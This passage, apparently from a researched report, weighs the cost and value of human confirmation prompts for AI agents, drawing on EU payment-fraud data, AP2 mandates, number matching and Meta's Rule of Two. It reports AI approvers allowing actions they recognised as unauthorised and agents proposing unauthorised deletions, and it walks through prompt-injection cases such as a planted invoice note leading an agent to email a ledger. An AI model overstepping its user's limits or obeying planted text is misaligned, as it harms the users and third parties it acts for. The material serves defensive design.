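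Yang and colleagues then added the missing rule to each request, such as that the agent could delete only the user's own files from one project. The approvers then allowed 8–26% of those 132 actions, down from 67–92%, and also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents started the same jobs again with the rules in place, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs.

The remaining errors weren't all due to missing information. Codex's approver sometimes identified an action as unauthorised by the user but allowed it anyway, usually because the damage looked small or reversible. These tests included no attacks on the agents, so the improvement may not hold when an attacker plants instructions.

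These results support Wang and colleagues' claim that people have to supply some input, but don't show that people have to approve each action. In the tests, the useful human input was a sentence or two at the start. Wang and colleagues themselves say that frequent prompts turn users into "OK-button machines", and they want models to help people state their intentions rather than replace them.

Real users will write worse rules than the researchers did, since Yang and colleagues took theirs from the test's answer key. A person reading a confirmation prompt also knows things they forgot to put in the rules. The bookkeeper may realise only on seeing the request that last year's ledger includes a client who has since gone to a competitor. Neither study tested people on the same unauthorised actions, so we don't know how many a person would have caught.

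How users state a limit also affects how long it lasts. If the bookkeeper types "don't email anyone except the auditor" into the conversation, Claude Code's approver will enforce it. But the approver rereads the conversation each time it checks an action, so the limit can be lost when the software shortens a long session to save space. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic tells users to put the limit in the program's settings as a rule that blocks the action.

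## What happened to payment fraud when a confirmation was added or dropped?

European law requires banks to ask customers to confirm most electronic payments but lets them skip confirmation for some. Banks must report fraud on both kinds. Their figures cover about 111 billion card payments in 2024 alone, a far larger sample than in any experiment on agents.

### The European rule

The rule, called strong customer authentication, requires payers to prove who they are with two of three kinds of factor: something they know (a password), something they have (a phone) and something they are (a fingerprint). The factors must be independent, so that a thief who gets one doesn't automatically get the other.

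For remote payments, such as those made online, the payer's approval also produces a code that works only for one amount and one payee. A thief who intercepts the code for a €50 payment to a stationery supplier can't use it to send €5,000 to someone else.

The rule applies in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Banks and other payment companies may skip authentication for:

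- contactless payments in shops and small online payments, up to a limit on their number or total value
- unattended machines such as toll gates
- payees on a list that the customer has authenticated, and repeat payments after the first
- transfers between a customer's own accounts at the same bank
- payments through companies' own secure systems
- remote payments that the payment company's risk analysis rates as low-risk

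A payment company that uses an exemption to skip the confirmation step becomes liable for any unauthorised payment that results, so it has a reason to skip the step only where the saved effort is worth more than the expected fraud losses.

### Fraud with and without authentication

The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, compares the two kinds of payment. All figures in the table are by value, for 2024.

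| Type of payment | Fraud rate | Share authenticated | Fraud rate without authentication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 0.033% | 64% | Twice as high within the EEA, three times as high if the payee's bank was outside it |
| E-money (such as prepaid balances) | 0.018% | 70% | Higher, both within the EEA and outside |
| Credit transfers | 0.001% | 77% | Lower, though very low either way |

Authenticated credit transfers had more fraud than exempt ones. The EBA and ECB explain that banks tend to authenticate the larger and riskier transfers, while the exempt ones include payments that people make to themselves. Authenticated transfers could therefore have more fraud even if authentication stopped most thieves.

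For cards, the same selection should make unauthenticated payments look safer than they are, so the twofold difference may understate the benefit of authentication. But the two groups of card payments also differ in other ways. For instance, remote card payments had 13 times the fraud rate of in-person payments, so a different share of remote payments in each group could produce a gap even if authentication did nothing.

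In its announcement of the report, EBA (2025) also notes that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where the law doesn't require authentication. Missing authentication can explain only part of that difference. Outside the EEA, authenticated card payments had about a third of the fraud rate of unauthenticated ones. If every card payment there had been authenticated and had that lower fraud rate, the rate would still have been at least five or six times the domestic one.

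### Where dropping the step was cheap

The exemptions show more clearly what happens when payments skip a confirmation step. In the second half of 2024, the fraud rate rounded to 0.00% for low-value contactless payments in shops and was 0.11% for low-value remote card payments.

Both exemptions limit how much a thief can take before the customer has to authenticate again. The difference is probably the cost per target. To misuse a contactless card, a thief usually has to get hold of the card or phone, whereas someone with a list of stolen card numbers can try thousands of them online. The break-even formula would predict this difference.

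The exemption for low-risk remote payments is the closest parallel to an automated approver, since a risk analysis decides which payments can go through without asking anyone. Although the exempted card payments were chosen because they looked safe, their fraud rate was 0.09% in the first half of 2024 and 0.08% in the second, about the same as the 0.091% for all remote card payments that year.

Perhaps the payments selected through the analysis were safer, but dropping authentication offset their lower risk. Fraudsters may also have learned what a low-risk payment looks like. The EBA and ECB suggest that they target payments likely to fall under common exemptions.

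Credit transfers to payees on a customer's trusted list had a fraud rate of 0.004% in both halves of 2024, compared with 0.001% for credit transfers as a whole. A trusted list works much like an agent's "always allow" button. The EBA and ECB don't say how the thieves did it, but persuading a customer once to add a payee could be enough to allow many fraudulent payments.

Companies may also apply an exemption too broadly. They reported 26% of unauthenticated remote card payments as outside the scope of the rule, a share the EBA and ECB consider high enough to need investigating.

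### Victims who confirm the payment themselves

A thief who can't get past authentication can try to persuade the customer to authenticate. For example, the thief may call the customer, pretend to be from the bank's fraud department, and ask them to move money to a "safe account". A code tied to the amount and payee doesn't prevent this, because the customer approves the thief's account and amount.

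This kind of manipulation made up 65% of credit transfer fraud by value in 2023 and 74% in 2024. Total credit transfer fraud rose by 24% in 2024, to €2.5 billion. These figures imply that manipulation grew from about €1.3 billion to €1.9 billion, while all other credit transfer fraud fell slightly, from about €0.7 billion to €0.65 billion.

The data begin in 2022, after authentication became compulsory, so they can't show what the rule changed. Scams might have grown anyway, since social networks make it easier to find victims and win their trust. But the contrast with card fraud suggests that authentication did push thieves towards manipulating victims, which they seem to do mainly when they can't take the money directly. Manipulation made up only about 9% of remote card fraud in 2024, while stolen card details accounted for more than 56%.

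Persuasion takes more work per victim, and the pattern of thefts reflects this:

| | Cards | Credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments in 2024 | 17.06 million | 1.17 million |
| Average fraudulent payment | €76 | €2,155 |
| Average payment of any kind | about €36 | €5,370 |

The EBA and ECB write that authentication makes indiscriminate attacks on credit transfers less effective, so fraudsters have to tailor their approach to individual victims. In Herley's terms, authentication made a scalable attack non-scalable. Some of the difference in amounts arises because people use transfers for larger sums and cards often have lower limits.

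This helps most customers, whom a thief will never call, but hurts those who are called, because they usually bear the loss. Customers bore about 85% of credit transfer losses in 2024, compared with 38% for cards. The EBA and ECB suggest that some banks may treat every authenticated payment as authorised by the customer, which would leave a deceived customer with little claim to a refund. Practice varies between countries, and in Austria customers bore only 59%.

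A confirmation step can therefore protect the bank better than the customer. It gives the bank a record that the customer approved the payment, and a bank that doesn't pay for scams has less reason to make the question effective. Britain shifted some of the cost to banks in October 2024, when its Payment Systems Regulator began requiring them to refund most victims of such scams. The sending and receiving banks split the cost of each refund.

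Fraud is still a problem in Ireland, where more than 10% of people reported being a victim in 2025, up from 3.9% in 2019, according to The Irish Times' *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says* (2026). EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026) puts the 2025 losses recorded by payment companies based in Ireland at €112.7 million, of which customers bore €84 million. The central bank's deputy governor, Mary-Elizabeth McMunn, called for stronger safeguards.

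Since October 2025, most payment companies in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number and tell the payer the result before sending the money. This would help a bookkeeper who receives an invoice with a false account number, but not if the thief has opened an account in a similar name or persuades the payer to ignore the warning.

### Number matching

Workplace logins are a smaller example of how the form of a confirmation step matters. Many companies protect accounts with an app that sends a request to the employee's phone, where one tap approves it. A thief who has the password can trigger these requests repeatedly.

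In September 2022, an attacker did this to an Uber contractor. Uber said the requests kept the attacker out at first, but the contractor eventually accepted one.

With number matching, the login screen shows a number that the employee must type into the app. An employee who didn't start the login can't see the number, so they can't approve the login just to make the phone stop buzzing. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recommended the method in October 2022 to organisations that relied on simple approvals, and Microsoft made it compulsory for approval requests in its Authenticator app in May 2023.

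Number matching removes the easiest mistake without requiring people to become more vigilant, because approval depends on a number that only the person logging in should have. The attacker can still phone the employee, pretend to be the IT department and read out the number, but that takes work for each victim.

Number matching wouldn't do much for the invoice assistant. It distinguishes a login the employee started from one a stranger started. The bookkeeper did start the reconciliation, so any number the agent's software displayed would appear on the bookkeeper's own screen, whether the request came from the task or from the planted note.

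### How an agent proves that its user agreed

Payment systems assume that the customer is at the checkout, which may not be true when an agent shops for them. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is meant to replace that assumption with signed evidence of what the customer wanted.

The evidence consists of two digitally signed records, called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how it may pay and goes to the companies that handle the money, which can include the card network. The network can then issue a payment credential limited to that purchase. A cryptographic fingerprint of the merchant's checkout links the two mandates, so swapping in a different basket later would be detectable.

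When the user is present, the process works like this:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a final version with the items and the price.
2. A trusted screen shows the user the basket and the payment.
3. The user approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the screen's software signs both mandates.
4. The merchant and the payment companies each check the signatures and details before the purchase goes through.

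AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the trusted screen to run on ordinary code, without a language model. A hijacked agent can still put the wrong item in the basket, but it can't misdescribe the basket when the user approves it. This improves on an approval box like the one in Claude for Excel, which left out the formula. As with Europe's payment codes, the user's approval covers one payee and one amount.

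When the user won't be there, they sign a set of conditions instead. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying two concert tickets close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they go on sale. The agent later finds tickets and signs the final purchase with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies check that signature against the user's conditions, again with ordinary code.

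The conditions can limit:

- which merchants and products the agent may choose
- the amount of each payment, and the total budget
- how often it may pay, and between which dates
- which card or account it may use

The user's signed permission also names the agent's key, so another agent can't use the permission. AP2 recommends that the permission expire as soon as the task allows.

### What the limits stop

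Nobody asks the user again about purchases within these limits, so the catch rate (d) for a harmful purchase that meets every condition is close to zero. The rate should be 100% for a purchase that breaks a condition, however persuasive the planted text is. Suppose the bookkeeper allows an agent to pay five named suppliers up to $2,000 each this month. A planted note telling the agent to pay the "auditors" a $50 fee would fail because they aren't on the list, but one of the five suppliers could still inflate an invoice to $2,000.

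Vague conditions leave an attacker much more room. A ticket seller could plant text that leads an agent to buy the seller's worst seats for $999. If the user's conditions covered only the event and the price, every check would pass. A condition like "close to the main stage" protects the buyer only if someone turns it into a list of acceptable tickets that software can check.

The agent itself drafts the conditions. If it has already read planted text, it might propose a higher limit or an extra payee, and the user would have to notice this before signing. The user still confirms, but only once, at the start, and has to imagine everything the agent could do within the limits.

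A merchant or payment company that isn't sure a purchase matches what the user wanted can ask the user to approve it. This should help with honest misunderstandings. But a dishonest merchant has no reason to ask, so protection against theft depends on the payment companies, which may not know what the user meant by "a good seat".

Some limits also rely on the agent's software behaving properly. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse a permission for a second purchase unless it has received a rejection for the first, but a hijacked agent may not follow the rule. One solution in AP2's *Implementation Considerations* is to have ordinary code check each purchase before it is signed with the agent's key. A budget likewise works only if someone tracks the agent's total spending.

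Europe has a rough precedent for approving once and paying later, because a customer can authenticate an agreement that lets a merchant charge their card in future, as with many subscriptions. The fraud rate on these merchant-initiated payments was 0.15% in the first half of 2024 and 0.12% in the second, above the 0.091% for all remote card payments. Fraud might be lower on agents' payments, since AP2's conditions can be much narrower than permission to charge a card, but these rates are a reason to keep those payments small.

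### Who is liable when an agent pays?

AP2 doesn't specify who bears the loss from a bad purchase. Its documentation lists the user, the agent's developer, the merchant, the card issuer and others as candidates. According to the documentation, the signed records should help payment networks work out the rules. The records can show what the user approved and what the agent bought, but not whether the agent chose the seats because of planted text.

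The European experience suggests that a signed mandate could work against users. If a bank treats a scam victim's fingerprint as authorisation, it might treat a signed set of conditions the same way and refuse to refund anything the agent bought within them. Europe's exemptions make whoever skips the final confirmation liable for unauthorised payments. A similar rule for agent purchases would give companies more reason to keep the conditions tight.

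AP2 also allows the agent's provider to sign on the user's behalf. The mandate is then only the provider's claim that the user agreed, which is weaker evidence in a dispute between the user and the provider.

The industry tried to agree on common standards for agent payments in 2026. Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes login standards, and released the version that lets agents pay while the user is away. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reports that the alliance set up two groups in April to define how agents verify a user's intent and make payments. Mastercard contributed its Verifiable Intent framework. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, warns that without a standard, many incompatible payment systems could emerge, each with its own level of security.

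Banks have been more cautious. Relying largely on unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that large US banks had found agents inside customers' accounts, generally because the customers had handed over their passwords. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi restricted outside agents, and Morgan Stanley began blocking them, though it said it hadn't seen "rogue AI agents" on its platforms. Most banks allow read-only access or are moving towards it, so that an agent can see a balance but not move money.

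Read-only access stops an agent hijacked by a planted note from making a payment through the bank, but the agent can still send the account history to a thief. Bank executives also told Mills that they struggle to tell whether an agent in an account is following its user's instructions, so they would have difficulty blocking only the bad payments.

### How far the comparison goes

Authentication mainly checks whether the customer is really there. When an agent is hijacked, the customer is there or has given the agent permission, but the agent has been misled. This is closer to a scam in which the victim confirms the payment than to theft with a stolen card. The halving of card fraud in Europe therefore shouldn't be used in the break-even formula as a 50% catch rate for an agent's confirmation step.

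An agent can also undermine two-factor authentication. If it can log in to the customer's bank account and read the codes the bank texts, a successful login no longer shows that a person approved anything. A fingerprint check on the customer's phone avoids this, provided the agent can't operate the phone.

Payments are easier to protect than most of what agents do. Each has a payee and an amount that software can compare with a limit, and it passes through a bank that can look for odd patterns across millions of customers. Banks can sometimes recover the money, although losses rose by 23% in 2024 while the value of fraud rose by only 17%, which suggests that they recovered a smaller share than the year before. An email with the ledger attached, by contrast, has no amount to cap, and nobody can reverse it once it is sent.

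The way thieves responded does carry over to AI agents. They targeted payments that nobody had to confirm, and when someone did have to confirm, they tried to manipulate that person. A company that drops confirmation for an agent's "low-risk" emails should expect attackers to write requests that look low-risk, and one that keeps it should expect them to phone the bookkeeper to get a request approved.

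## Which confirmation steps are worth the user's time?

A confirmation step takes up the user's time whenever it appears, but it prevents a loss only when the request is harmful and the user refuses it. On average, a step is worth keeping if

π·d·L > c + (1 − π)·f·W

- π is the chance that a request is harmful.
- d is the catch rate.
- L is the loss that a harmful request would cause.
- c is the cost of the time it takes to answer.
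- f is the share of harmless requests that the person refuses.
- W is the cost of each of those wrong refusals.

L is usually larger than V, the attacker's gain.

### The case for ignoring security advice

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, applied this kind of calculation to advice about passwords, phishing and browser warnings. He argues that users are rational to ignore most of it. Everyone who follows the advice spends effort on it every day, but it helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims. Advice does more harm than good if the burden of following it is greater than the reduction in risk multiplied by the harm.

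Herley puts the share of users who fell victim to phishing at about 0.37% a year, and he assumes that each spent ten hours sorting it out. Spread over all users, that is 2.2 minutes a year, or 0.36 seconds a day, so even advice that ended phishing would take more time than it saved if following it took longer than 0.36 seconds a day. (Herley gives this as the limit for advice that halves the risk, but that limit should be 0.18 seconds.) Someone who spent a minute a day checking web addresses would lose 164 times as much time as the average user lost to phishing.

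Herley blames the people who write security advice for treating users' time as free. He values it at twice the minimum wage, which makes an hour from each of America's 180 million internet users worth $2.6 billion.

Herley's argument is convincing against a prompt that appears hundreds of times a day and almost never stops anything, but less so against prompts that protect a ledger. Banks covered most phishing losses in 2009, so victims mainly lost time, whereas a leak of a firm's secrets can't be reversed. Herley also had an estimate of how many people fell victim to phishing, and there is no good equivalent estimate for agents.

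A firm that counts its own harmful requests could still underestimate π, because a confirmation step that makes attacks unprofitable deters thieves from trying. The firm needs the π it would face without the step, which is hard to know before removing it.

### How often a prompt has to be needed

The decision times from Hossain and colleagues' experiment give a rough value for c. At $60 an hour, a second costs about 1.7 cents. The ordinary prompt took a median of 16.3 seconds, or $0.27, and people caught 45% of harmful requests. Leaving wrong refusals aside for now, it pays for itself against a $1,000 loss if

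π > 0.27 / (0.45 × 1,000)

which is about 1 request in 1,650. The fullest prompt, with a summary of the consequences, took 33.2 seconds ($0.55) and had a catch rate of 75.8%. It needs about 1 harmful request in 1,370, because it takes twice as long but doesn't catch twice as much.

The fuller prompt costs another 28 cents per request and catches another 31% of harmful requests, so it is still the better choice if more than about 1 request in 1,100 is harmful. The ordinary prompt is better value only when the rate is between 1 in 1,650 and 1 in 1,100.

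The table repeats the calculation for a tired approver and for two other losses. The $5 loss is a bad edit that takes five minutes to reverse. The $50,000 loss is the leaked ledger from the earlier example, including the harm to suppliers and customers.

| Prompt | $5 loss, easily undone | $1,000 loss | $50,000 loss, impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (16.3 seconds, 45% caught) | 1 in 8 | 1 in 1,650 | 1 in 82,800 |
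| Fuller (33.2 seconds, 75.8% caught) | 1 in 7 | 1 in 1,370 | 1 in 68,500 |
| Ordinary, tired approver (16.3 seconds, 5% caught) | Never worthwhile | 1 in 184 | 1 in 9,200 |

Whether a confirmation step is worth the user's time depends far more on the size of the possible loss than on the design of the confirmation prompt. If a file has saved versions, confirming every edit wastes time unless the agent is constantly wrong. But it is worth asking the user before the agent sends the company's ledger outside the firm, even if harmful requests are very rare.

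A firm that counts only its own $10,000 share of the ledger's loss will drop the ordinary prompt when fewer than 1 request in 16,600 is harmful, even though the prompt is worthwhile for everyone affected until that rate falls below 1 in 82,800.

The tired approver probably takes less than 16.3 seconds. Someone who clicks "allow" after two seconds uses about 3 cents' worth of time, so at a 5% catch rate the prompt is worthwhile if at least 1 request in 1,500 would cause a $1,000 loss. By this measure, careless clicking is almost as good value as careful reading, though it still lets 95% of the harm through. The measure also leaves out the interruption. If each prompt also breaks the user's concentration for a minute, at least 1 request in 48 must be harmful for the prompt to be worthwhile.

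Some confirmation prompts wouldn't be worth the user's time even if the user caught every harmful request. For a bookkeeper who did, a 16.3-second prompt guarding against a $1,000 loss would be worth the time only if at least 1 in about 3,700 requests were harmful.

### Wrong refusals and workarounds

People in the experiment refused 8.3% of harmless requests with the ordinary prompt and 14.2% with the fuller one. Suppose each wrong refusal takes two minutes to sort out, so W is $2. For a $1,000 loss, the ordinary prompt is worth the user's time if at least about 1 request in 1,030 is harmful, and the fuller one if at least about 1 in 910 is. If a wrong refusal delays a payment and costs $20, those rates become about 1 in 230 and 1 in 220.

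Real users, who see far fewer harmful requests, would probably refuse less of both kinds.

Users may also avoid a demanding prompt. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that people can be pushed towards less governed tools when controls make legitimate work difficult. If a quarter of users switch to bypass mode to avoid the fuller prompt, the average catch rate falls from 75.8% to about 57%. Once about 41% have switched, the ordinary prompt would protect the firm better, provided everyone kept using it.

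### Each prompt makes the next one weaker

The calculation so far treats each prompt separately. But routine prompts also add to approval fatigue, which makes users less careful with the important prompts that follow.

Suppose a bookkeeper answers 60 prompts a day. Of these, 58 concern edits that would cost $5 to reverse, and two concern emails that could leak the $50,000 ledger. One request of each kind in 10,000 is harmful. With all 60 prompts, the bookkeeper is tired and catches 5% of harmful requests. With only the two email prompts, the catch rate is 17%. (These are the late and early refusal rates in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers.)

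With all 60 prompts in place, the two email prompts prevent an average loss of $0.50 a day and take up $0.54 of the bookkeeper's time, so they aren't quite worth keeping. The other 58 prevent a loss of less than a cent a day and cost almost $16. Removing those 58 raises the value of the two email prompts to $1.70 a day, about three times their cost. A firm that judged the email prompts before removing the other 58 might have removed the wrong ones.

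The size of this effect is uncertain, because fatigue may not explain all of the fall from 17% to 5%, and Yan's study found no sign that people judge prompts more carefully when they see fewer. Removing routine prompts may also take time to work, since users could keep clicking "allow" out of habit.

Herley compares users' attention to a village pasture that everyone overgrazes. The bookkeeper's agent, browser, bank and operating system all draw on the same attention, and a company that adds a prompt weakens the other companies' prompts but doesn't bear that harm. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (2011) makes the same argument about false alarms and suggests a Pigovian tax, a charge meant to match the harm an activity does to others. A tax on software companies for each dialog box is unlikely, but an employer could give its software teams a limited number of prompts to share.

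A dialog's design can regain some attention from people who have stopped reading. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested dialogs that highlighted the most important information or temporarily blocked the risky choice. After people had got used to a dialog, they were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision with the versions that made them attend to the key field. Delays also take up users' time, so they make sense for an email to a new address but would be maddening for routine edits.

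### What a refusal is worth to other people

A refusal can also protect people who never see the request, if it leads someone to shut the attack down. Suppose a planted note is about to reach another 10,000 firms, where it will work on 1% of agents and cost each victim $1,000. If people catch 45% of the resulting requests, those firms will lose $55,000 in total. If one refusal in 100 leads to a shutdown, each refusal is worth up to $550 to the other firms. (It is worth less if somebody else would have stopped the attack anyway.)

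Adding $550 to the $1,000 loss lowers the rate of harmful requests at which the ordinary prompt becomes worthwhile from 1 in 1,650 to about 1 in 2,570. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, each user is better off turning the prompt off, although users as a whole would be better off keeping it.

A vendor can increase this benefit with little burden on users by making "deny" also send a report, with the user's permission. Many more refusals will then reach someone who can compare them. The vendor would still have to separate a few real attacks from many mistaken refusals.

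### Plans and checkpoints

Asking users to approve a plan is cheap because it happens once. A careful two-minute reading costs $2 of the user's time, about as much as seven ordinary prompts. Plan approval protects against planted text mainly through the later prompts, which ask the user about departures from the plan. Departures should be rarer than ordinary actions and more often harmful, so these prompts are better value than ordinary ones.

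For long jobs, users can also check the work at chosen points along the way. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents and found that they typically looked at the result, went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. Checking only at the end lengthens both the search and the repeated work, while checking after every step takes too much time when nothing is wrong.

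The model estimates the chance of a mistake at each step and the time each stage of a repair would take. It then works backwards from the end of the job to find the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time. In a test with 48 people and simulated agents, using these checkpoints took 13.54% less time than checking only at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred it.

Zhou and colleagues designed the model for accidental mistakes, and two of its assumptions fail against an attacker. It assumes that the agent can redo a bad step, but nobody can take back an emailed ledger. It also assumes that mistakes happen by chance, but an attacker who knows the schedule can make the agent act just after a checkpoint. Checkpoints are a good way to make sure the agent reconciles the invoices correctly, but the email still needs separate approval before it is sent.

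### Irreversible and outward actions

Many designers would ask the user to confirm only actions that can't be reversed or that affect outsiders. *The Prompt Injection Problem*, a guide for engineers by manveerc, divides actions into three tiers. The agent can read without asking. It can make reversible changes, such as creating a draft, while software logs them and rolls them back if something looks wrong. It needs approval from a person or a second model to send emails, move money, delete data or change access.

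The table of losses supports this division. So does OpenAI's record of 10,000 agent actions, in which Auto-review refused seven of the 720 requests to leave the sandbox. If those seven were the only harmful actions, a user asked to confirm every action would see 1 harmful request in about 1,430, which makes confirmation borderline worthwhile for a $1,000 loss. A user asked to confirm only requests to leave the sandbox would see 1 in about 100. The comparison is rough, because Auto-review may have refused harmless requests and approved harmful ones, and most overreaching actions probably cost much less than $1,000.

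Deciding which actions should require confirmation is harder. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that tries to renew the firm's document-signing subscription before it lapses. The vendor and the amount may both be within the payment rules, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. A rule based only on the amount would allow the renewal.

Letting an agent read data without asking is also riskier than it looks. OpenAI points out that requiring approval before sending doesn't undo the agent's reading of sensitive data or stop that data from leaving by another permitted route, as it did in EchoLeak. A firm that lets its agent read freely therefore has to find and close the other routes, because a confirmation prompt on the email tool only covers data sent through that tool.

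### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test for when an agent needs supervision. It considers three properties:

- [A] The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent may have any two of these in one session. If it needs all three, it shouldn't work autonomously, and a person or "another reliable means of validation" has to supervise it.

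The invoice assistant has all three, since it reads suppliers' invoices, opens the ledger and sends email. The firm could remove any one of them. It could let the agent read invoices only from trusted suppliers, but that fails if a thief breaks into a supplier's mailbox. It could withhold the ledger, but then the agent couldn't do the job. The most practical choice is to restrict the email tool, either by limiting it to approved recipients or by having the bookkeeper check each message. The bookkeeper could also send the totals by hand, which would take perhaps a minute a month.

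Meta also lets an agent change which two properties it has during a session. For example, an agent could research suppliers on the open web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens the firm's files. Text planted on a web page could still be in the agent's context, but the agent would have no way to send the files out.

The rule is useful because nobody has to recognise an injection to apply it, but it doesn't account for the size of the possible loss. An agent that reads newsletters, sees one person's calendar and posts reminders has all three properties, and so does an agent with access to a company's bank account. The first agent's owner should not have to spend as much effort on supervision as the second's.

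Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning and that its rule doesn't address agents' mistakes. It also expects the rule to fit some popular uses badly, such as background work where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective, and is researching whether other agents could supervise instead. A human supervisor who catches 5% of harmful requests would satisfy the rule but give little protection.

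### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

OpenAI argues that companies should expect some manipulation to succeed and should limit the damage. It compares an agent to a customer support worker who can give refunds. Customers will sometimes lie to the worker, so the company's software caps refunds, whatever the worker believes. OpenAI advises companies to ask what controls a human in the agent's position would have and to build those.

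Its guide for companies calls the worst thing an agent can do before someone else has to decide the "maximum completed effect". A cap on this lowers L and so reduces the need for prompts. If the agent can refund at most $200, an ordinary prompt is worthwhile only if more than about 1 refund in 330 is harmful. The company can reasonably let small refunds through and prompt people only for larger ones, as long as it also caps the total. Otherwise a hijacked agent could give the same customer $200 fifty times.

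A cap protects each company better than it deters thieves. The invoice attacker in the break-even example wanted only $50 from each company, so a $200 limit wouldn't affect that attack.

Data is harder to cap than money, but a firm can still limit what an attacker could steal. To reconcile October's invoices, the assistant needs October's entries but probably not five years of customers' prices. Giving it only those entries takes some setup time but none of the bookkeeper's attention afterwards.

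### Showing consequences, and asking less often

When an action needs approval, OpenAI's guide recommends showing the person its effect, the resource it touches and its destination, rather than just the name of a familiar service. Hossain and colleagues argue that the prompt should also repeat the user's original restriction word for word and link each claim to its evidence. Even with a detailed prompt, an approval protects the user only if the action that runs is the one they approved.

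A full log of the agent's steps is less worth the user's time than a summary of consequences. People in the experiment spent longer on the log than on the summary and caught no more harmful requests with it. Both were more tiring than the ordinary prompt, which people rated at 27 on a standard workload scale, compared with 44 for the log and 43 for the summary.

That is a good reason to use the fuller prompt sparingly, and software can help choose when. Hossain and colleagues' monitor, which tracks where a file's contents came from, flagged 107 of 120 harmful requests and only five of 120 harmless ones. It couldn't classify six of the harmful requests and two of the harmless ones. The researchers suggest sending these uncertain cases to a person. A firm could also have a person review the flagged requests instead of blocking them automatically.

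Suppose a firm does both, and 1 request in 1,000 is harmful.

| Who sees the fuller prompt | Prompts per 1,000 requests | Cost of time | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews everything | 1,000 | $553 | 75.8% |
| A person reviews what the monitor flags or can't judge | about 59 | $33 | about 71% |

The second arrangement keeps nearly all the protection and takes 6% as much of the user's time as the first. About 1 in 63 of the requests that reach the user would be harmful, which might also keep the user more alert. But the monitor's scores come from scripted tests in which it had a complete record of the agent's actions, and the calculation assumes that people judge the requests it selects as well as they judge requests in general.

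### Limiting repeated requests

A lower cap on repeated requests stops more attacks but also ends more legitimate work. The table uses the fuller prompt's catch rate and wrong refusals, and assumes people judge each repeated request independently.

| Refusals before the task ends | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests that never go through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 14% |
| 2 | 42% | 2% |
| 3 | 56% | 0.3% |

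Ending the task after one refusal seems right when the agent asks to send the ledger outside the firm, since the bookkeeper can start again. For a $5 edit, allowing three refusals would be more sensible, if the agent needs to ask at all. People who have refused a harmless request once may well refuse it again, so raising the cap on refusals would save less of the legitimate work than the table suggests.

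### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, but the Act doesn't require a confirmation step before each action. The oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 14*. It has to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context in which people use the system.

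These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the law's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products under Annex I. The law firm Cooley reports that the law postponing the deadlines took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the timeline, one reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready.

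Annex III includes systems that screen job applicants, so a recruiter's agent that scores CVs could fall under Article 14. An assistant that reconciles invoices probably wouldn't, and theft from a company isn't mainly a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Vendors and their customers will therefore still decide whether to keep confirmation steps for most of the agents that thieves would want to target.

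Where Article 14 does apply, a prompt that people approve without reading may not be enough, because the law requires effective oversight. It also requires that the people responsible for oversight be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness alone may not help much, since few people in Li and colleagues' experiment noticed a compromised assistant after a warning at the start.
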